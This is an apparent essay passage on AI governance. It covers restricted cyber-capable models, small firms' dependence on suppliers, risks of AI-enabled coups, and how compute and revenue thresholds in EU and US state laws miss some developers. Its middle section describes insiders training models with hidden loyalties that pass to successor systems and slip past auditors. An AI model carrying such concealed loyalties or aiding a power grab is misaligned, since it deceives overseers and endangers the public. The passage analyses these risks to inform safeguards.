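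Suppliers already withhold their strongest tools for cyberattack and defence from most customers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, many of them large technology companies or organisations that maintain widely used software, and it later also restricted Mythos 5. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra in September. The version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities, according to Axios.

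There is a good reason to restrict a model that finds weaknesses in software, because it helps attackers as well as defenders. And when Microsoft uses a restricted model to repair a weakness, the ten-person firm is protected too. But a small security company can't compete for work that needs a model it isn't allowed to use. If developers also restricted models for advanced biology, chemistry or AI research, small organisations would lose the chance to lead in the fields where a better model matters most.

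In this world, users and suppliers share responsibility. The user chooses the task, while the supplier trains the model and can watch for misuse. Suppliers are rich enough to pay for serious damage, and investigators can get records from them. This makes accountability much stronger than it would be among a hundred small developers, as long as the suppliers themselves are held accountable.

How much a small user gains from the leading model depends on its alternatives. Suppose a firm's work is worth $5 million a year when it uses the leading model and $4.5 million when it uses an open-weight model that is a few months behind. The leading model's supplier can then charge at most $500,000 more than the open-weight model costs to run, and the firm keeps the rest. Without an open-weight model or a rival supplier, the leading supplier could charge far more. Followers that never lead can still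 help small users a great deal by limiting what the leaders can charge.

The main threat to this arrangement is that suppliers might move into their customers' businesses. They can see what sells, and a supplier with permission to learn from thousands of firms could build knowledge of their trades. Pooling experience also spreads the cost of training over more copies of the system, as Drexler notes. Small users would be safest in work that depends on what suppliers can't observe, such as local knowledge, a laboratory's unpublished results or a client's trust.

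### A handful of people in command of many machines

The dangers are very different when a few people control a large automated organisation. It would be small only in headcount, and its owners would not need to rent anything from a supplier that could refuse them.

So far, anyone trying to seize power by force has needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, but forces they were counting on refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this need for cooperation, even in established democracies.

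They worry about leaders who replace soldiers, officials or engineers with AI systems that obey only them. But a person does not have to lead a country to gain power in this way. Someone inside an AI company could train its models to secretly serve a particular person or group, and armies and ministries might then install those models without knowing it. If the models helped to build their successors, they could pass the hidden loyalty on. Alternatively, a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, break into computers and design weapons, while everyone else worked with weaker ones.

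A larger staff makes a plot more likely to be exposed, by the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. If 500 people know, the chance that at least one exposes it is more than 99%. If five people know, it is 4.9%. Any one person's ability to act alone is dangerous if they could release a harmful system, but it is also a protection because they could tell the police about a plot. This calculation also depends on independence, and frightened or well-paid employees may all keep quiet for the same reason.

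AI systems could in principle take over this role by refusing unlawful orders or reporting them. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train their models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and share the strongest abilities with several independent groups. These proposals would work best if governments and developers adopted them while companies still had large staffs, because a leader who already had an obedient automated workforce would have little reason to accept them.

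For a time, outsiders could still stop such an organisation. They could cut off the electricity, repairs and new chips its data centres would need, and police could arrest its leaders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no single group controls them all. It also recommends keeping leading AI systems available to many parties.

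Speed may be the greater difficulty. The same paper considers a century of technological progress happening in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Faster research wouldn't speed up courts, parliaments or elections, so a few people advised by fast AI systems could make many moves before a judge had read the first filing.

The company could still have a board, auditors and shareholders, so formal accountability might look unchanged. But they would learn about the company from reports its AI systems wrote, and they would know few employees who could contradict those reports. Most of the income would go to the owners, because the company would pay hardly any wages. The public would benefit through taxes and cheaper services, but only while the owners remained subject to the law.

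Control of a small leading organisation could be fragile at first and very durable later. A blackmailer can threaten one executive far more easily than a staff of 5,000. A government that takes over an AI company today needs the company's engineers to stay, but it would need far fewer people's consent if AI did the engineering. The founders might therefore lose control to a politician, a thief or one another. Whoever ended up in charge could be much harder to remove, particularly if AI also ran the police and the army.

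No one has carried out a coup this way, and the argument relies on abilities that AI systems do not have. They can't replace an army, and people still direct the work at the leading developers. A company could be almost fully automated long before a state was, because so much of its work happens on computers. Three or four such companies could restrain one another as long as their leaders remained rivals, so the danger is greatest if one gets far ahead.

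### Laws aimed at large developers

Legislators have mostly identified the leading developers by their training compute and revenue. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer then has to assess and reduce that risk. California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its fullest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall on those that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds, and Illinois' SB 315 appears to do the same.

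The table sets out the thresholds and whom each measure would miss in each world.

| Measure | Training compute | Yearly revenue | Many small developers | Many small users | A few people in command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations | No threshold | Misses models below the threshold, unless the European Commission designates them | Misses most users, though separate rules cover high-risk uses such as hiring | Largely misses a developer that keeps its model for internal use |
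| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million for the fullest duties | Misses developers below the compute threshold, and asks less of those with little revenue | Misses users | Asks less of a secretive project with little revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million | Misses most small developers | Misses users | Misses a secretive project with little revenue |
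| Illinois' SB 315 | Apparently the same as California's | Apparently the same as California's | Probably misses most small developers | Probably misses users | Probably misses a secretive project with little revenue |

A training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $22 million, and one of 10²⁶ about $220 million, if chips rent for $2 an hour and run at a quarter of their rated speed. Thresholds based on compute or revenue are sensible ways to identify today's leaders without burdening every startup. OpenAI and Anthropic each earn more than $500 million in a week or two, and few organisations would unintentionally spend $220 million on a training run.

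A neolab could lead and still be exempt from part of California's AI law. Safe Superintelligence has raised about $8 billion, enough to pay for many training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Because it sells nothing, it could do such a run without becoming a large developer under the state's definition. It would still have to publish some information about any such model it released and report serious incidents.

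A method that needed little compute would fall below the compute thresholds. Carlsmith's middle estimate implied that thirty years of human-like learning might take about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. Ordinary progress also brings a given level of performance below the thresholds over time. If the compute needed for that performance halves every eight months, a developer can match a model at the Californian threshold with a tenth of the operations after a little over two years.

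Buterin made this criticism of SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. He thought this threshold was too closely tied to the technology of the time, and pointed to DeepSeek's low training cost and to models that use more of their compute to answer questions. DeepSeek's published figure left out most of the company's spending, but a threshold based only on the training run would also exclude it.

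The thresholds work much better where small organisations rent their models. They miss the ten-person firm but cover its supplier, which can see unusual requests and close accounts. They are weaker for open-weight models, because the developer cannot monitor what people do with a model they run on their own computers.

A handful of people running a very large, automated company would exceed every legal threshold if they sold its services. Enforcement would then depend on the people inside the company. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, but this safeguard, valuable at a company with 5,000 staff, is weak at one with 50. It also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but the developers write those summaries themselves.

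To prepare for an emergency, Buterin proposes that makers of industrial AI hardware build in a component that stops the hardware working unless three international bodies all sign an approval every week. Governments could then cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two. This could halt a large automated organisation, along with the suppliers that small users depend on. It would do much less against many developers using a method that needs little compute, because Buterin would leave consumer hardware alone.

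Regulators could also base a developer's duties on what its model can do. The European Commission can already designate a model below the compute threshold if it is capable enough. But officials have to know that a model exists before they can have it tested. Large projects attract attention through their chip orders, electricity use and hiring, while small ones are generally harder to monitor, as Bostrom warned in 2014. A cloud company may be the only outsider that could notice a small developer's work, and it may not be able to tell that work apart from thousands of ordinary computing jobs.
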